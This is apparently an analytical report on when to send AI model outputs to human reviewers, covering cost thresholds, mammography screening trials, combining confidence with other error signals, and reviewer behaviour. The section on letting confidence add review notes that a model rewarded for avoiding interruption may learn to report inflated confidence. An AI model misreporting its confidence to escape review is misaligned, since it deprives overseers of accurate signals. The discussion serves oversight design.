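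Some organisations may prefer a quota, such as reviewing the 200 least confident answers each day. This keeps the workload steady but lets the quality of the unread answers vary. If 400 answers arrive with confidence 0.60, 200 go out unread and about 80 of those are wrong. On a quiet day, people fill the quota with answers that hardly need review. If a delay does little harm, it is often better to hold the excess cases until someone can read them.

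The cost threshold is useful even when there are too few reviewers to apply it. In the example, leaving an answer at 0.60 confidence unread costs €20 in expected errors, while having a perfect reviewer read it would cost €5. Leaving 200 such answers unread therefore costs about €3,000 more than reviewing them, and the organisation can compare that figure with the cost of more staff.

### Thresholds inside language models

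An agent that can ask a person for help applies some threshold for asking, even if nobody has set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these implicit thresholds in eight models, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

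Each prompt also contained an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model. For example, a prompt might include the fact that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The language model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to these choices and defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would pass half of the cases to a person.

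| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost ÷ review cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The last column follows from the cost formula. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would pass more than half of the cases to a person even at perfect accuracy. The prompts for this test did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would greatly reduce the number of cases that people review, even though nobody had decided to review fewer. The thresholds are rough summaries, because some models did not pass on steadily fewer cases as accuracy rose.

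DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed cases on. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But the estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low for some groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high for some groups of comments, so correcting its average bias would not have fixed these errors.

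Telling the models the costs of errors and reviews helped to varying degrees. When an error costs four times as much as a review, the best confidence threshold is 75%. Cost information raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices from 62.0% to 63.9%. Extended reasoning alone gave 61.9%, and the two together gave 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 75.8% with cost information alone, and to 87.1% with extended reasoning as well. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write in their introduction that stating costs has no effect by itself, but this is true only of Qwen3.5-9B.

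Their best results came from fine-tuning, in which they trained Qwen3.5-9B further on worked answers that copied the accuracy figure from the prompt, calculated the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which was not part of its training. Without an accuracy figure in the prompt, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. It then chose correctly in about 84% of cases overall, but in only 48% to 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review.

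The training therefore taught the model to apply the cost formula, but not to estimate how likely it was to be wrong. Ordinary software can do the same arithmetic. None of the eight models is among today's most capable. A stronger model may do the calculation without special training, but it would still need a reliable accuracy figure. An organisation that has measured that figure can set the threshold in the surrounding software, where staff can inspect it and it stays the same when the model changes.

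### When a fixed review rule is better

The cost formula is hard to apply when an error would be very expensive. If an error costs €1 million and a review costs €5, the threshold is 0.999995, which allows five errors per million answers. An organisation that checks n answers and finds no errors can be 95% sure only that the error rate is below about 3/n. It would therefore need about 600,000 faultless answers of the same kind to show that the error rate is below five per million. For rare and serious decisions it will never have that many, so it is better to send them all to a person than to set a threshold that nobody can test.

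Actions that can't be undone add another problem, because discovering a mistake later doesn't help. Errors can also come in clusters, because the same model handles every case. After a faulty update, an agent might misread a date format and delete thousands of current folders as expired, each with confidence 0.99. With a fixed review rule, a person sees the first request and has a chance to stop the rest.

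Actions that need permission have to go to someone with the authority to approve them. For example, a manager can refuse a payment even if the agent has the right amount and recipient.

Fixed review rules also cost money. If a company makes 50 payments above €10,000 each day and a review costs €5, reviewing them all costs €250 a day. With perfect reviewers, this pays for itself if it prevents one €10,000 error every 40 days, or one in 2,000 payments. The reviewer in the earlier table would miss one in five errors. A rule that covered every payment would be much harder to justify, and might produce so many routine requests that reviewers approve them without reading.

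The rule should therefore cover a narrow class of cases that software can recognise from facts, such as the amount, the recipient or the absence of a backup. If the agent decides which actions are severe, its judgement again determines which cases a person reviews. An organisation can sometimes make an action less severe. For example, if it keeps deleted folders in an archive for 30 days, deletion becomes reversible and an ordinary threshold may be enough.

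### Letting confidence add review but not remove it

A stricter policy lets a model's low confidence add review but never lets its high confidence remove it. The policy treats the two differently because the confidence comes from the model under review. A misleading document that causes a wrong answer may also cause high confidence in that answer, and a model rewarded for finishing without interruption may learn to report high confidence. As the previous section reported, 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors on RewardBench had a confidence of at least 0.9. Acting on low confidence is much less risky because the worst result is usually an unnecessary review.

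The policy needs a baseline level of review that applies regardless of confidence. Without one, adding review below 0.90 is the same as removing it above 0.90. Suppose the baseline is one review of every answer, and uncertain answers can get a second. In the running example, this baseline requires 800 more reviews than reviewing only the answers below 0.90. The extra reviews cost €4,000 and, if reviewers are perfect, prevent 40 errors, which is €100 for each €50 error prevented.

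Reviewing every answer also protects against a failure of the confidence score. Suppose a fault could make the model report 0.99 for every answer. No answers would then be reviewed, and the 120 errors would cost €6,000, compared with €5,000 for reviewing everything. At €50 per error, reviewing everything is worth its price only if the chance of such a fault is above two-thirds. At €80 per error, a chance of 15% is enough. Above €100, the cost formula already sends every answer to a person, so a separate policy of reviewing everything changes nothing. The policy is therefore most useful when errors cost a little less than €100 and the organisation has reason to doubt the score.

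For routine work, a reasonable compromise is to skip review of high-confidence cases only where the organisation has itself measured the error rate for that type of case. It should still review a random sample of these cases, so that it notices if the error rate rises.

### Suspicion scores in breast screening

The largest studies of routing by score come from breast screening. Their scores measure suspicion, which rises with the probability q that an image shows cancer, rather than confidence in the sense used so far. If the model chooses the likelier of "cancer" and "normal", its confidence is the larger of q and 1 − q. A q of 0.02 therefore means a confidence of 0.98 in "normal", and confidence is lowest when q is 0.50.

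Screening programmes give extra attention to the most suspicious images, including those on which the model is most certain, because missing a cancer is much worse than looking twice. Sending the least confident cases to a person would instead select images with q near 0.50. The cost formula also supports reviewing the most suspicious images. If the model would otherwise close a case as normal, the chance of error is q, so a perfect reviewer should look whenever q > R/E. This threshold can be far below 0.50 when E is very large.

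The two kinds of score are also easy to confuse in content moderation, where a score of 0.03 for "hateful" may mean a confidence of 0.97 in "not hateful". A queue that put the lowest scores first would then start with the posts the model rates least likely to be hateful.

### MASAI

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a suspicion score could be used to reserve the second reading for the riskiest images. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, a commercial system, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

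*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results from two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a screening did not detect them.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
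| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's standard of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the difference as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%.

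Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Randomisation should have made the underlying risk similar, so many of the 65 additional cancers were probably ones that would otherwise have appeared later. Some may never have caused harm, but they still count as successes when calculating the share of cancers found at screening. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

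MASAI also can't show how much of the result came from routing, because the AI helped the radiologists in other ways. They could see the risk score while reading, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas after first reading the image without them. They were supposed to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, although they called back only 38.9% of this group. Replacing two readings with one would normally be expected to miss some cancers, so the increase in detection probably came from the scores and marks. Separating the effects would require a trial that gave some radiologists only the routing.

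At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial supports using a low score to skip the second reading, but not both readings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Italian screening guidelines now suggest this use.

The same cut-off can also select a different share of cases in a new setting or after an update. Transpara's developer had calibrated the scores so that each would go to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of examinations in the trial received a 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers,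 so a rule like MASAI's would have given most of them a single reading.

### Decision referral and PRAIM

A different design lets the AI classify only the cases on which it is confident. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) calls this decision referral and simulates it on past German mammograms. The system labels an image normal if its suspicion score is below a low threshold and suspicious if the score is above a high one. Radiologists decide the cases in between.

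At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone detected 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of normal examinations, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist. When the AI decided only the cases it was confident about and radiologists decided the rest, cancer detection was 2.6 percentage points higher than for the radiologist alone, and correct clearance was 1.0 point higher. This happened because the AI was much more accurate on its confident cases than on all cases. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident label, and it included only cancers that routine screening had found. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study.

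*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of the system in practice that covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged about 57% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert prompted radiologists to look again if they had judged the examination unsuspicious. The remaining examinations had no label.

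After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists called back 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. They saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About 9% of the warnings led to a diagnosis, so labelling these cases "cancer" would usually have been wrong, even though a second look was worthwhile. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers, but the second radiologist might have noticed some of them.

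PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for difficult images. Because of this selection, the researchers had to replace their original analysis. They gave more weight to examinations that, based on which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal, were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

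The result for women called back depends heavily on this adjustment. In the raw data, radiologists called back 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. The main adjustment also did not distinguish the most suspicious examinations from the others without a normal tag, so some selection bias may remain. However, a test that should have shown no effect found a difference of only 0.8%, and several other methods also supported the detection result.

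Other evidence gives some reason for caution. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) found larger and more precise gains in non-randomised studies than in randomised and paired trials combined, a pattern that selection effects would produce. But MASAI was randomised and found a larger gain than PRAIM, so a real effect of PRAIM's size is plausible.

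PRAIM also helps to estimate the burden of reviewing cases that a model has confidently cleared. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or one in about 7,700. For each of these cancers, they also called back about 94 women who did not have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the main analysis.

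That calculation may underestimate the number of cancers missed. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations tagged as normal. That is 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. The difference may be due to chance or to which examinations people chose to read with AI. Radiologists may also have read less carefully when they saw that the software had tagged an image as normal. Before a screening programme stops reading such images, it should have radiologists read a sample of them without seeing the tag.

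## How should confidence be combined with other signals?

An organisation can combine a model's confidence with other evidence of error into a single probability of error, as long as it doesn't count the same evidence twice. The harm an error would do should affect the threshold for review, not the probability. A missing permission should stop an action no matter how unlikely an error is.

### Signals about error and conditions for acting

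Suppose a model reads invoices and prepares payments. Several signals may bear on each payment, and they should affect different things.

| Signal | Example | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The model gives the amount a confidence of 0.88 | The starting estimate of the chance of error |
| Retrieved evidence | The purchase order shows a different amount | The chance of error |
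| Rule or test failure | The due date is earlier than the invoice date | The chance of error |
| Disagreement between models | Another model reads a different amount | The chance of error |
| A person's own judgement | A clerk reads the amount without seeing the model's answer | The chance of error |
| Unfamiliar input | The invoice is in a language that the calibration data did not include | How far to rely on the confidence score |
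| Severity | The payment is for €40,000 | The threshold for review |
| Missing authorisation | No manager has approved the supplier | Whether the payment can go ahead |

Signals about error can offset one another. For instance, fairly low model confidence matters less if the purchase order matches. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls this kind of weighing compensatory and gives the example of a university applicant whose high grades make up for a lower test score.

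Missing authorisation shouldn't be combined with confidence in this way. Suppose an organisation treats a missing approval as a warning that multiplies the odds of error by 20. A payment with a confidence of 0.999 would then have an estimated 2% chance of error, so it would pass a threshold of 0.90 without approval. A more confident model would make more unapproved payments. The software should therefore check approval separately, before the score, as it would with a fixed review rule.

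Severity should also stay out of the estimate. If it raised the estimate, the estimate would no longer be a probability of error that staff could check against outcomes. Severity belongs in the cost formula, where it moves the threshold.

A warning that the input is unfamiliar is harder to weigh, because the confidence score itself may be unreliable on such input, as with the handwritten forms in the first section. Until someone has measured the error rate on the new kind of invoice, it is safer to have people review those invoices than to guess how much weight the warning deserves.

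### Adding evidence in log-odds

If the chance of error is p, the odds of error are p/(1 − p). A 12% chance means odds of 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136. A warning multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the warning appears on wrong answers divided by how often it appears on right ones.

Suppose 1,000 invoice amounts each have a confidence of 0.88, and 120 of them are wrong. The purchase order conflicts with 30% of the wrong amounts and, perhaps because of late discounts, with 10% of the right ones, so the likelihood ratio of a conflict is 3. That makes 36 wrong amounts and 88 right ones with a conflict. An amount with a conflict therefore has a 29% chance of being wrong (36/124), compared with 12% for the whole group.

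Suppose another model disagrees with 30% of the wrong amounts and 10% of the right ones, regardless of whether the purchase order conflicts. Both warnings appear on about 11 wrong amounts and 9 right ones, so the chance of error is 55%. The odds of error are 0.136 × 3 × 3 = 1.23. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds start at −1.99 and each warning adds 1.10, which gives 0.21, or 55%. The absence of a warning is also evidence. If the purchase order conflicts but the other model agrees with the amount, the chance of error falls from 29% to 24%.

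The sum overstates the chance of error when warnings overlap. Suppose the extra warning comes from another program that compares the same amount with the same purchase order. It appears on the same 124 amounts, so the chance of error is still 29%, but adding 1.10 twice gives 55%. If a review costs €20 and an error costs €50, even a perfect reviewer is worth the money only when the chance of error is above 40%. Double counting would therefore send all 124 amounts to a person at a loss.

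Most real signals partly overlap, as one model's estimates before and after the same task do. Suppose the other model disagrees with 60% of the wrong amounts and 40% of the right ones among those that conflict with the purchase order. Its disagreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the two warnings together give a 38% probability that the amount is wrong. The ratio for a new signal therefore has to come from cases that already have the other signals, including a similar confidence score. A warning that appears mainly on low-confidence answers may add almost no information beyond the confidence score.

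### A combined score for content moderation

Measuring every ratio by hand soon becomes impractical, so researchers usually fit all the weights at once. Bachar and colleagues' moderation system does this in four steps.

The system computes more than two dozen features for each moderation decision, most of them from the probabilities of the possible answer digits. These include the highest probability, the gap between the two highest, and the entropy, which is larger when the probability is more evenly spread. The other features are the model's stated confidence, as a number and as one of five bands, and a flag for each of the two "inconclusive" digits. Bachar and colleagues also tried having the models reason in writing first, but this inflated confidence and worsened calibration, so they left it out of their results.

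**Fitting the weights.** Many of the features are near-duplicates. If only two answers are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, then the highest probability, the gap and the entropy all depend on p alone and rank cases identically. In the tests, the AUROCs of these three signals were within 0.01 of one another for every model. The system uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

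average of (z − score)² + λ × (sum of squared weights),

where z is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Fitting the weights together avoids double counting, because two identical features have to share one effect. Without the penalty, weights of 10 and −9 would fit as well as 0.5 and 0.5, and near-duplicates often produce such extreme weights by chance. The penalty favours the even split.

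**Calibrating the score.** A fitted curve then converts the score to a probability. With Platt scaling's S-shaped curve, the weighted features add up in log-odds, as the warnings on the invoices do.

To choose a threshold, Bachar and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training cases, tried values from 0.35 to 0.70 on them, and kept the one with the lowest calculated cost. The chosen threshold was usually near 0.5.

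The system was tested on two datasets. One has 1,680 English texts with labels for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, with labels for death and military conflict, for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and for children's content. For each model, the table compares the AUROC of the best single signal with that of the combined score.

| Model | Texts: best single signal | Texts: combined | Videos: best single signal | Videos: combined |
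|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | not tested | 0.748 | 0.747 |
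| Llama 3.2 11B | not tested | not tested | 0.708 | 0.707 |

On the texts, the combined score ranked errors better for all seven models, though the gain for GPT-4o was negligible. On the videos, it did better for only three of nine models. Each video test contained just 45 errors, so most of the differences there could be due to chance. All of these models are well behind the best current models.

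Some of the gain on the texts may also come from how the tests worked. An "inconclusive" answer can't match a yes-or-no label, so it presumably always counts as an error, and a flag for such answers would then identify some errors by definition. Bachar and colleagues also balanced the data by removing correct decisions that closely resembled wrong ones. Their description suggests they did this before separating the test cases, which would make the test easier than real moderation.

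The reported costs overstate the savings compared with no review. A routing rule's total cost is the cost of its reviews plus the cost of the errors left uncaught. Bachar and colleagues also subtract the cost of every error that a reviewer catches. This counts each catch twice, because the total already excludes caught errors. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, they report a cost of $127 without review and $38 with the combined score, which suggests a saving of 70%. Their accuracy scores and review counts imply that 148 reviews caught about 105 of the 150 errors, leaving about 45 uncaught. If a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, the total is 45 + 0.64 × 148, or about the cost of 140 errors, which is a saving of about 7% compared with the cost of 150 errors without review.

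The double counting also favours too many reviews, because it makes a review look worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 32%, although the assumed costs justify one only above 64%. In another table, for other cost ratios, GPT-4o mini's cost falls from 78 to 38 as reviews become more expensive, which is impossible when the same cases are reviewed.

The comparison with single signals is better supported. For GPT-4o mini, the single signal that required the fewest reviews took 331 to catch about 117 errors. The combined score caught almost as many with fewer than half the reviews.

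Seven of the nine researchers work at Zefr, a company that checks online content for advertisers, and their cost estimates reflect a business's point of view. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the revenue a company loses when customers leave. They didn't count harm to the people who see the content.

### Missing evidence and unclear policy

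A reviewer can't tell from a combined score of 0.55 why a decision is doubtful, and the reason can matter more than the number. Bachar and colleagues therefore use the two "inconclusive" flags both to predict errors and to choose a response.

Suppose a video shows someone handling white powder, but the transcript is missing. More evidence could settle whether the video is about drugs or baking. The case should go to an experienced reviewer or to someone who can obtain the transcript.

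Suppose a video of a memorial ceremony includes an old photograph of a dead soldier, and the guidelines on death and military conflict don't cover historical images. The reviewer has all the evidence but would have to invent a rule, and a colleague might invent a different one. Sending every such video to a person would take up reviewers' time and still give inconsistent decisions. It is better to have the policy team settle the question once and then use the answer for later cases.

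There is little evidence on how reliable these flags are. Fewer than 5% of the decisions were inconclusive. Removing the flags from the combined score clearly raised costs for the two Gemini Flash-Lite models. This shows that the flags help to predict errors, but not that the models give the right reason. Before relying on the flags, an organisation should ask moderators to check the reason in a sample of flagged cases.

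### Combining a model's probability with a person's answer

A person's answer can enter the same calculation. Suppose a clerk judges invoice amounts without seeing the model's output, and rejects 90% of the wrong amounts and 10% of the right ones. A rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the clerk rejects an amount for which the model's confidence is 0.88, the chance of error rises from 12% to 55%, so the organisation should side with the clerk. If the model's confidence were 0.95, the chance of error would rise to only 32%, and the organisation should side with the model. The threshold is 0.90, where the model's confidence equals the clerk's accuracy.

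Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, extend this to any number of labels. When a person chooses label i, the probability that the true label is j is proportional to

(how often people choose i when the truth is j) × (the model's calibrated probability of j).

In one example, a person labelled a distorted photograph of a bear as a dog. The model's calibrated probability for "bear" was 0.78, and combining it with the person's label still gave "bear" a probability of 0.74.

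The gain depends on the model's confidence. If only each source's label and overall accuracy are known, the best policy is always to follow the more accurate source when they disagree, so the other adds nothing. Confidence shows when to follow the less accurate source instead, but it has to be calibrated. If the model in the invoice example reported 0.99 instead of 0.88, the chance of error would be calculated as 8%, and the model would wrongly prevail over the clerk. Kerrigan and colleagues tested this by changing an image classifier's confidence without changing its labels. Overconfidence moved the combined error rate towards the classifier's own, and underconfidence moved it towards the human one.

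They tested the method on photographs that online workers had labelled:

| Photographs | People's error rate | Model's error rate | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in 10 categories | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Distorted photographs in 16 categories | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

About ten labelled images were enough to fit a useful combination, because the method starts by assuming that people are about as accurate as the model was on its training data. Ten images hardly change that assumption, which may be a poor one for a reviewer whose accuracy nobody has measured. Kerrigan and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which assumes less about the data. It was slightly more accurate in some cases but needed far more labels.

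People can also report how sure they are. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 145 participants to label distorted photographs and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. For the most distorted images, combining only a person's and a model's labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the model's confidence raised this to 70.7%, and adding the person's rating, which takes only a moment to give, raised it slightly further to 72.2%.

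### Why correlated errors limit the gain

All of these calculations assume that, for any given right answer, a mistake by the person doesn't make a mistake by the model more likely. In practice, a blurred invoice may mislead both. If the clerk misses 10% of wrong amounts overall but 30% of those where the model is confident, the likelihood ratio for a rejection of a confident answer falls from 9 to 7. Agreement between the clerk and the model is also weaker evidence than it seems.

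Steyvers and colleagues estimated how closely the underlying scores of people and models moved together, including on images that both found hard. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a model, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. If a person and a model are equally accurate, their formulas imply that combining them strengthens the signal, relative to the noise, by a factor of

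√(2/(1 + ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0 the signal becomes 41% stronger, with 0.4 it becomes 20% stronger, and with 0.7 only 8%. At ρ = 1 there is no gain.

This explains why a model can be worth adding even when it is less accurate than a second person, as long as the difference isn't too large. Across 320 comparisons, a person paired with a model beat both a pair of people and a pair of models only when the person and the model were about equally accurate. AlexNet, the weakest of the five networks, sometimes added less than a second person did. A second model of a similar kind is often a poor check on the first because both may agree on the same wrong answer.

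The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues shows the same effect in text. On the sentences sent to people, the model was 27 percentage points less accurate than on the full set, while the human majority verdict was only 9 points less accurate. The sentences that were difficult for the model and for people overlapped little enough for the routing to help.

The correlations from photographs may not carry over to language models, which learn from human writing and may share more of people's mistakes. An organisation can estimate how much its staff's mistakes overlap with the model's by having staff answer a sample of cases before they see its output. An answer given afterwards may already reflect that output, so combining the two could be another form of double counting.

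### Fitted or equal weights?

When there are few labelled cases, fitted weights can predict less well than a cruder rule. Dawes compared three ways of predicting an outcome from the same measurements: human judgement, a formula with fitted weights, and a formula that gives every measurement equal weight. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of the comparisons. The fitted weights were tested on cases that were not used to fit them.

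| Outcome | Data | Human judgement | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did better than equal weights only for the diagnoses, where there were 78 patients for each test score. Dawes concludes that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per measurement to do better than equal ones. With less data, they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Equal weights aren't affected by such patterns, and they lose surprisingly little accuracy when the best weights are unequal. If X and Y are uncorrelated, for example, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

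For predicting a model's mistakes, the number of errors probably matters more than the number of cases, because errors are rare. Five signals would then need 75 to 100 errors, which means labelling about 600 to 800 cases at an error rate of 12%. By this standard, Bachar and colleagues had enough data for the texts, with roughly 20 errors per feature in training, but not for the videos, with about four. This shortage may help explain why the combined score helped so little with the videos, though the penalty on large weights and the near-duplicate features make it less serious. They did not test equal weights, so it is unclear whether a simpler score would have done better.

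An organisation with few labels can start with equal weights. It should choose one signal from each source, because three versions of the same token probability would otherwise count three times. The signals need comparable scales, and a higher value must indicate a higher risk of error in each. For yes-or-no warnings, equal weighting means counting the warnings. The count is not a probability, so someone still has to measure the error rate at each count, but that takes far fewer labels than fitting a weight for every signal. Fitted weights become worthwhile when there are enough errors to learn from, or when one signal is clearly much stronger than the others.

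### A formula or a person at the end

A formula can combine the signals into a decision, or a person can look at them separately and decide. The best argument for a formula is that people are good at choosing which information to look at but poor at combining it. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula based on the doctors' feature scores did. A formula also treats identical cases identically, and staff can test changes to it on past cases before using them.

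People often resist formulas because a formula's mistakes can look foolish. One hospital stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better.

The best argument for using a person is that a person can find information that isn't among the signals. A clerk who phones a supplier may learn that an invoice is a duplicate, even though every signal looks normal. People had no chance to use this advantage in the comparisons Dawes reviewed, because they worked from the same coded measurements as the formulas. Someone who sees the signals separately also knows what to check. A conflict with the purchase order and an unfamiliar language call for different checks, but both may produce the same combined score.

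Jain and colleagues found some support for showing raters the evidence rather than the model's conclusion. Accuracy across the whole set rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when raters of the low-confidence sentences saw search results and quotations from them, but not the model's verdict or confidence. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice.

If a formula is more accurate than a person who has no information beyond the signals, asking that person to decide will probably make results worse. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly argues that people can improve their results just by always following an accurate model, which leaves little reason to involve them apart from legal and ethical considerations.

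For most review processes, a formula is the better choice for routing, where thousands of cases must be ranked by the same few signals. When a case reaches a reviewer who has the time and means to look further, the separate signals are more useful than the combined score. If reviewers decide only from the signals on a screen, the organisation should compare their decisions with the formula's on cases with known answers, and keep the human step only if it improves the results or if the law or the organisation's own rules require it.

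## How do reviewers judge when they can see the model's confidence?

Reviewers who see a model's answer tend to move towards it, even when it is wrong. In most experiments, showing a confidence score beside the answer has done little to prevent this. For uncertain cases, the most promising alternative is to show reviewers the evidence the model found without its verdict, but in the one study that tested this thoroughly, it helped only inexperienced reviewers.

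### Sending uncertain sentences to people

That study is the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, whose routing results appeared in earlier sections. Its 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict counted as the right answer.

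The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and an average of 33 runs passed an automatic format check. Its confidence was the level of agreement among those runs, which ranged from 0.5 to 1 because there were only two possible verdicts.

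The model was right 87.7% of the time, while individual online workers without special training in fact-checking were right 75.1% of the time. With an average of 5.5 workers per sentence, their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7%. Sending people the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, because the human majority was right on about 30 more of these sentences than the model was.

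Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high for new ones. The exact value is not critical, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone. A later round reached 90.3% at the same threshold, but it reused the same sentences and model verdicts, so it shows only that the result holds with new human ratings.

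### Ten ways to present an uncertain case

In the next round, Jain and colleagues divided workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help. Another saw only the search results, and a third also saw the quotations the model had selected as evidence. Six saw different combinations of the model's evidence and reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw a "debate" between two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

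Confidence appeared as a word and a number, such as "low (65%)". The instructions explained it as the likelihood that the model's verdict was right, and warned that the model could be wrong.

The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. The value of 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
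|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84% | clearly worse |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

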